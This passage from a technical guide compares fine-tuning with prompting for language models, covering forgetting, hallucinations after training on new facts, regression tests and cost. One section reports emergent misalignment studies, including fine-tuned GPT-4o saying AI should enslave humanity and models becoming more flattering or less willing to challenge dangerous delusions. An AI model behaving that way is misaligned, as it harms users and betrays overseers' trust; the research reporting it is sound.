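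| Adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 | 90.0 | 0.0 | −5.1 |

Neither adapters nor the weight penalty reliably protected instruction following, and on Galician both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A small learning rate protected it, but the model learned less of the new skill. The team's adaptive method is based on a proof that the upper limit on forgetting in one step grows roughly with η√L, where η is the learning rate and L is the current training loss. The method therefore divides the learning rate by √L, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

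The team chose the adapters' settings for the best score on the new task, so gentler settings might have preserved more. Even with gentler settings, losses can build up over repeated fine-tuning. *GAIN* (2026) reports almost no forgetting after adapting a model to one domain with adapters at a low learning rate, but average forgetting of 10.2% after eight domains in a row. A developer who retrains an adapter every month should therefore test it after each retraining.

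Mixing in earlier training data works well when the developer has it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that replaying old examples was a strong baseline. In their own version, the current model answers old prompts, and only the high-scoring answers are added to the training data. Replaying low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the original examples.

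The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured the gain on the training task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
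| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative drop is a small improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, though it lost only 5.6 points on IFEval after supervised training.

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. The model forgot less because it trained on its own current outputs. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) avoided most of it. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit without reinforcement learning.

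*RL's Razor* (2025) offers the related explanation that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning moves them less. Chen and colleagues found that this didn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits, but that the model learned the new task more slowly.

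In the comparison with GRPO, a fixed rule could score every answer. A developer who wants a warmer tone would need a judge to score answers, which would have the weaknesses described earlier.

### More invented facts after training on new ones

A company might fine-tune a model on its product catalogue to teach it about the products. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed why this is risky in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each factual question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

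The model learned unknown facts more slowly, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. When half the set is unknown, accuracy is 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything.

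Long training made the damage much worse. A model trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best if training stopped at the best point, usually after five to ten epochs, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the harm.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It didn't fall when they trained only on known facts.

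The main cause seems to be interference between similar names. After a model learned the locations of invented places such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With a million invented places, accuracy fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes instead of names, it fell by at most four points, even though the model learned just as many facts. Product names that resemble existing names may therefore be riskier than serial numbers.

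Their best remedy penalises changes in the model's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{earlier}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a copy saved early in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to two, while the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Accuracy was 91% with this method and 78% to 84% with adapters or penalties on the weights. Adapters protected factual accuracy better than full training in tests by Ghosh and colleagues, but a developer can't count on that advantage.

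If the model needs only a new format or style, training just its attention layers may be enough. This kept accuracy on known facts at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps. For a product catalogue, putting the relevant entries in the prompt avoids the problem.

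### Shorter and more uniform text

Fine-tuning on short answers can make a model's responses shorter on other tasks too. After Qwen3-4B learned the facts about invented authors, its average response on IFEval shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters. Prashant and colleagues suggest that the shorter responses partly explain its lower score, since they may leave out required content. Training for length can cause the opposite problem, as with the long-story model described earlier, which repeated more than half its lines.

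Fine-tuning can also make a model's responses more alike. If 80 of 100 training replies open with "Thanks for reaching out", training makes that opening more likely even where another would suit the customer better. Each reply may be acceptable on its own, so the repetition won't show up in a pass rate. To detect it, an evaluator has to sample many responses and compare their openings, phrases and structure with the original model's.

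The training data can help developers predict side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a model read a dataset and predict how training on it would change persona, vocabulary, default format, refusals and other behaviour on unrelated prompts. Developers can then test each prediction.

### Changes in conduct outside the task

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none.

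The effect depends on the apparent purpose of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier report on the same work, Betley et al. prevented it by presenting the insecure code as material for security education. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions, so a handful of test questions can miss it.

Ordinary-looking data can have a milder version of this effect. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 defensible answers about economics with a right-wing or left-wing slant. Its answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same political direction, while its score on school mathematics changed by no more than a point. Training on 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, with no false claims, lowered its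 score for challenging users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.59. Mixing in general data didn't remove the political shift. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt caused a much smaller shift, although five examples are far fewer than 200.

An evaluator therefore needs to ask questions far from the task and sample several answers to each. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, 20 samples have a 64% chance of including at least one, and about 60 samples are needed for a 95% chance.

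### When the damage matters less

Much of this damage is avoidable. The method in *GIFT* (2026), which trains adapters for a task and merges them into an instruction-tuned model, left MMLU and IFEval scores intact for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some damage may also be quick to repair. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that later fine-tuning reversed earlier safety training more strongly when its data were less varied, but that the model relearned the safe behaviour faster than it had first learned it.

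A model that serves one task may not need the skills it lost. A tool that only extracts invoice numbers doesn't need to know chemistry, and ordinary software can send other requests elsewhere. But many narrow tasks depend on general skills. The nutrition models served a single task, yet they failed when someone described a meal in another language or just said hello.

A developer who already has a damaged model can combine it with the original. Tang and colleagues gave the original model the fine-tuned model's answer and had it write the final reply. This kept 92.0% of the gain from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance, but it requires running two models. They tested the method on mathematics, code and nutrition, where the answer matters more than the wording. It may work less well for writing, because the original model could rewrite the text in its own style.

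### Regression tests for writing and dialogue

A regression test runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts to find anything that got worse. It should be large enough to detect the smallest loss that matters. With 300 prompts, if the two models get different verdicts on 10% of them, a difference of less than about 3.6 percentage points between their scores could be chance. Developers should also test copies saved during training, since the harm from training on new facts mostly appears late.

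For a writing model, the test should contain:

- new pieces of the kind it was trained to write, and the same requests with an added length, format or language constraint
- other kinds of writing that users might request, and messages that aren't writing requests
- source texts whose facts the output must preserve, and questions about facts the original model knew, especially those with names similar to names in the training data
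- 20 or more responses to each of several prompts, to compare length, repeated phrases and variety
- unrelated questions about politics, health and ethics, and requests that the model should refuse.

For a dialogue model, the test should check facts, variety and conduct in the same way, but over whole conversations. It should also contain:

- standing instructions that must hold for ten turns or more, including some that a user later contradicts
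- requests that arrive in pieces, and the same requests in one message
- users who change the subject, switch language or correct an earlier statement
- questions that depend on something the user said several turns before
- users who state a false or dangerous belief and press the model to agree.

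## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning and deciding between them

A regression test can show that a fine-tuned model has lost nothing important, but the developer still needs to know whether it does the job better than a well-prompted model. Published comparisons have conflicting results, partly because the tasks differ and partly because many studies gave one method an advantage.

### Dialogue

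In *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?*, where RAG means answering with retrieved documents, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2024) adapted two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, to four types of dialogue. They either prompted the model with the best of three instructions or fine-tuned it by training low-rank adapters. For every type except casual chat, they also tried giving the model documents found by a search, or the correct document. Crowd workers then judged the replies. The table shows each method's best result, whichever documents it was given.

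| Conversation (% of replies judged good) | Llama 2, prompted | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, fine-tuned | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 80 | 50 | 85 | 55 | 100 |
| Discussing a topic from Wikipedia | 85 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Hotels, restaurants and taxis | 60 | 85 | 65 | 90 | 95 |
| Questions about books and films | 80 | 75 | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Fine-tuning improved replies to travel requests, where a good reply follows a fairly narrow pattern, but made casual chat worse. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests that each is based on about 20 replies. A single reply would then change a figure by five points, so the differences in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance.

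Fine-tuning gave lower perplexity than prompting in every comparison. In casual chat, Llama's perplexity was 64.1 with a prompt and 5.7 after fine-tuning, although raters liked the fine-tuned replies much less. Perplexity is calculated from the same loss that fine-tuning reduces, so it favours the fine-tuned model.

For questions about books and films, having the right document mattered much more than the choice of method. Only 10% to 20% of answers were adequate without a document, compared with 70% to 80% with the correct one. With the documents the search found, the fine-tuned models did better (45% and 40%) than the prompted ones (35% and 25%). Prompting's small lead in the table therefore depends on the search always finding the correct document.

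Prompting and fine-tuning didn't get equal effort. Alghisi and colleagues wrote three instructions for each kind of conversation, but their training datasets held 9,000 to 20,000 conversations, or 47,000 questions.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a larger blind test in which 530 people from 52 countries talked with four assistants built on Llama 3.1. One was the standard model, and another had a description of the user in its prompt. The team trained the other two by DPO on people's earlier ratings of chatbot replies. One learned only from the pooled ratings, while the other also learned a separate representation of each user.

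| Assistant | First reply chosen as best (%) | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) | Average length of first reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 22.0 | – | 306 |
| User described in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | 262 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Fine-tuned for each user | 31.8 | +5.8 | 355 |

Fine-tuning did better than prompting, but reply length explains much of the result. Every extra 100 characters raised the odds that people chose a reply by 57%. After adjusting for length, the model fine-tuned for each user still beat the standard one, while the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen or ranked first. The fine-tuned models also flattered and agreed with users more, and people rated such replies higher.

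Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, so fine-tuning mainly taught the model what people in general like. A prompt could also ask for longer, more specific replies, but Kirk and colleagues tested only prompts that described the user.

### Tone and personal style

In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025), putting examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to answer 80 questions in each of six emotional tones, such as joy or disgust, and a classifier checked whether each answer had the right tone.

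| Method | Tone score (0–1) | Correct answers to factual questions (%) | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without examples | 0.739 | 97.5 | 0.981 |
| Best prompt with six examples | 0.785 | 97.5 | 0.969 |
| Fine-tuned on 96 examples | 0.743 | 90.4 | 0.781 |

The fine-tuned model often repeated itself, producing lists such as "It can get infected, it can get burned, it can get cut". This is good evidence against fine-tuning on 96 examples, but weak evidence about fine-tuning on more.

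Prompting's lead may also be partly luck, because Sahler and Jentzsch tried more than 20 prompts and picked the best one using the same questions they used for the final score. A prompt with six examples by a different writer, answering a different question, scored only 0.645, so the choice of examples mattered more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

Personal style is harder to prompt for, even with recent models. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing. Most of the models had difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, which shows that a test of style needs to check for copying. The study used deliberately simple prompts and did not include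 a fine-tuned model for comparison.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning on another kind of imitation, playing a pupil in an online maths lesson. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,147 real conversations, then refined it with DPO. Experienced maths teachers and tutors compared each generated reply with what the real pupil wrote, without knowing which method had produced the reply.

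| Simulated pupil | Same kind of reply as the real pupil (%) | Similarity of language (0–1) | Same mistake, when the real pupil made one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 61 | 0.32 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how this pupil behaved | 65 | 0.41 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 79 | 0.54 | 6 |

The small fine-tuned model sounded more like a pupil than the larger model did, even when the larger model had a summary of the conversation it was imitating. But the summary was much more useful for reproducing the pupil's mistakes. Training taught the model how pupils write in general, and the prompt supplied facts about a particular pupil. This matches the earlier results on simulated users, although Scarlatos and colleagues didn't run a prompt optimiser.

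### Prompts that suit one model and hurt another

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Software can check whether a design works, so researchers can easily test many prompts. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with ten kinds of prompt on two benchmarks. The table compares general Qwen2.5 models with VeriThoughts models of the same sizes, which their developers had fine-tuned for Verilog. It gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

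| Model and prompt (% solved) | VeriThoughts benchmark | VerilogEval benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General 7B, ordinary prompt | 80.1 | 46.3 |
| General 7B, best prompt | 86.0 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned 7B, ordinary prompt | 95.6 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuned 7B, structured prompt with reasoning | 67.9 | 45.9 |
| General 14B, ordinary prompt | 91.9 | 64.7 |
| General 14B, best prompt | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuned 14B, ordinary prompt | 95.3 | 60.0 |
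| Fine-tuned 14B, structured prompt with reasoning | 60.6 | 32.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, a better prompt closed only part of the gap between the general model and the fine-tuned one. At 14 billion, it nearly closed the gap on the first benchmark, which comes from the same project as the fine-tuned models. On the other benchmark, the general model was already ahead.

The best prompts for the general models all had fixed input and output fields and a reasoning step. The same kind of prompt cut the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score from 95.6% to 67.9%. Collini and colleagues think training on one rigid format weakened the model's ability to follow other instructions. A developer who gave both kinds of model the general models' best prompt would have concluded that fine-tuning had failed.

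The measured benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the number of attempts allowed. With a single attempt on the first benchmark, the general 7-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of tasks with its best prompt, and the fine-tuned one solved 76.4%. Allowing ten attempts therefore hides most of the benefit of fine-tuning, which matters because a chat user usually sees only one reply.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Its method alternates between optimising the prompt with GEPA and training the weights by reinforcement learning. On a set of hard document-search tasks, the resulting model scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with one optimised for the base model. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore revise its prompt too.

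### How many examples fine-tuning needs

Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, added as many as 1,000 examples of one task to a general instruction dataset and trained four 7-billion-parameter models on the mixture. The models first learned the output format, with little or no improvement in their answers, and the answers improved only after that. Examples with random labels could also teach the format. Starting with 100 examples written by GPT-4 reduced the number of human-written examples needed.

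In a second experiment, Faysse and colleagues fine-tuned base models and their instruction-tuned versions on single tasks. The instruction-tuned versions did better with 10 to 200 examples, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. These tasks had short answers, such as labels or names, so 200 examples isn't a reliable target for writing tasks. Sahler and Jentzsch's 96 examples were too few to prevent repetition. In another case, fine-tuning on 1,147 conversations made a small model play a pupil more realistically than GPT-4.1 did.

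A developer can measure how much data is needed by training on 100, 300 and 1,000 examples and plotting the scores. If the curve is flat, collecting more of the same data will probably not help.

Comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning shouldn't rely on word-overlap scores. After training on 1,000 examples, Faysse and colleagues' models scored 514% higher on ROUGE, a family of overlap measures that includes Rouge-L, but only 12% higher with human raters. Most of the ROUGE increase came from learning the expected format. *TalkFa* (2026) reports that fine-tuning nearly doubled the Rouge-L scores of two small Llama models on Farsi dialogue and helped larger models less. Human ratings in that study were only moderate, even for models with near-perfect scores on an automatic similarity measure.

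### What makes a comparison fair

The developer should write down what counts as success before seeing any results. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), an LLM judge compared hospital summaries by the medical model Med42 and by Llama for 200 patients. On overall quality, it preferred Med42 for 86 patients and Llama for 77, with 37 ties, which is no clear difference. It also judged which summary left out less relevant information and which added less. In 102 of the 135 cases where it picked a winner on both, the winners were different, so anyone who chose the criterion afterwards could have made either model look better.

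*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) recommends treating the prompted and fine-tuned versions as two ways to meet the same specification. In an example that summarises support tickets, each summary may have at most 80 tokens, and the severity rating must agree with a written rubric on at least 97% of 114 test tickets. If each version processes every ticket once, it can get up to three ratings wrong and still meet the 97% requirement.

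The test cases must also be new to both versions. A developer needs one set of examples for training and prompt writing, a second for choosing among versions, and a third to use once, as the final test. Choosing a prompt by its score on the final test makes the comparison unfair, just as training on that set would. Near-duplicates of the same customer message belong in the same set.

Putting equal effort into prompting and fine-tuning is probably the hardest condition to meet. An unprompted model is a weak baseline. In *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026), ChatGPT without a prompt wrote worse highlights for papers than BART, a much smaller model, but with a prompt it beat the best earlier systems on two of three datasets. In *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025), changing the prompt moved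 the average factual accuracy score by 0.56, while changing the model moved it by 0.37.

The ranking of prompt optimisers also varies by model. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) introduces an optimiser that beat five others on all five models tested, but second place changed from model to model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to write researchers' titles and found that the results depended heavily on the number of training examples and the number of passes through them.

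The developer can give the prompted and fine-tuned versions the same starting model, labelled examples, retrieved documents and working time. A prompt optimiser can use the fine-tuning examples. Each version should have its own best prompt and the same number of attempts per request.

Responses vary between samples, and fine-tuned models vary between training runs, so the developer should sample several responses to each case from each version and train the fine-tuned model at least three times. Ten responses to one customer message still count as one case, so the developer should average their scores before comparing the versions.

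Raters shouldn't know which version produced a response. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a good procedure. Two clinicians independently mark unsupported statements in each summary without knowing which model produced it, and the team then resolves their disagreements. Human raters need the same checks for order and length bias as LLM judges, because people in PRISM-X also favoured longer replies.

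LLM judges can help compare versions overall, but they are worse at predicting what a particular person likes. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. It reproduced the overall order of the assistants except for swapping the top two, but it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### From a failure to the cheapest remedy

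Before training anything, a developer should collect about 50 failures from the best current prompt and sort them by cause. Each row of the table below lists remedies roughly in order of cost.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to try first | What would justify fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Two people who read the instruction disagree about whether the output passes | Rewrite the instruction and the rubric | Nothing, until people agree |
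| Missing knowledge | The output passes when someone adds the right document to the prompt | Improve the search | The model has the right document but still misuses it |
| Unreliable compliance | The same request sometimes passes and sometimes fails | Examples, a program that checks and retries, a prompt optimiser, a stronger model | Too many failures remain, or retries cost too much |
| Target hard to describe | People can pick out good outputs but can't explain the choice in rules | Good examples in the prompt | Blind raters prefer the fine-tuned version on new cases |

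Unclear requests come first because the errors they cause can look like a weakness in the model. Dingler ran GEPA on eight support tickets, and the number classified correctly rose from six to seven. No version of the prompt got the last ticket right, because it fell between two severity levels that the rubric didn't separate clearly. More training examples would have helped only if someone had first decided where one level ended and the other began.

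When a model lacks knowledge, the developer can use the manual test to tell whether the search is bad or the model can't use what it finds. In *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen3 4B's score on a Panasonic industrial dataset from 46.6% to 63.1%, while adding retrieved documents changed the scores by less than half a point. Before choosing fine-tuning because of a result like this, the developer should check whether the search is finding the relevant pages, since Alghisi and colleagues got very large gains when they supplied the correct document. Fine-tuning on new facts may also make the model invent more information, and the developer has to repeat it when the facts change.

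When a model doesn't follow instructions reliably, the developer can run a failed request ten times. If six of the responses are good, the model can do the task, and a program that can recognise a good response could ask again after a bad one, although models tend to repeat their mistakes. If all ten fail despite a clear instruction and the right documents, the next thing to try is a stronger model. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the developer has to use a small model, for example because the data can't leave the company.

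Fine-tuning is most justified when the desired output is hard to describe, as with an author's style or a pupil's way of writing. Even then, it should be used only if it outperforms a prompt with examples.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants its support assistant to write refund replies the way its best agents do. A reply passes only if it meets every item on a rubric covering refund terms, tone and length. The company puts equal effort into optimising a prompt and fine-tuning a model, then tests both on the same 200 new customer messages. Raters don't know which version wrote each reply.

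| | Fine-tuned model passes | Fine-tuned model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model passes | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Prompted model fails | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The pass rates are 75% for the prompt and 82% for the fine-tuned model. The 166 cases where both passed or both failed reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 34. If b is the number won by the fine-tuned model and c the number won by the prompt, then

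$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-10)^2}{34} \approx 5.76$$

If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). If each version had been tested on a different set of 200 messages, the same pass rates would have given p ≈ 0.09, because some sets are harder than others.

The fine-tuned model is probably better, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 12.6 percentage points. If the true gain is seven points, the company would need about 270 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

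The company should also read the ten replies that only the prompted version got right. If they are all about the same refund rule, the fine-tuned model may have learned that rule wrongly, and adding one sentence to its prompt could fix it. After any such change, the company needs to test the model on new cases and run the regression tests.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning can save money by removing long instructions and examples from the prompt. If training costs F, each request saves t input tokens at a price of c per token, and serving the fine-tuned model costs an extra e per request, the company breaks even after

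$$N = \frac{F}{t\,c - e}$$

requests. Suppose training costs $5,000, including the preparation of examples, and each request saves 1,800 input tokens at $1 per million. With no extra serving cost, each request saves $0.0018, and the company breaks even after about 2.8 million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes about nine months.

If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, prompt caching raises the number of requests the company needs to break even from 2.8 million to about 28 million. Without caching, an extra serving cost of $0.001 per request raises it to 6.25 million. The provider might also retire the model before the company breaks even, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

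Better replies can save much more money than shorter prompts. If an employee corrects each failed reply at a cost of $0.50, a gain of seven points saves $0.035 per request, and the company recovers the $5,000 after about 143,000 requests. At the low end of the confidence interval, it needs about 710,000 requests. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes two to ten weeks, so even the smaller gain would justify the cost.

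When a better general model comes out, the company can run the optimised prompt on it, using fresh test cases, and compare it with the fine-tuned model. If the new model does as well at a similar price, the company can go back to prompting and avoid the cost of retraining.
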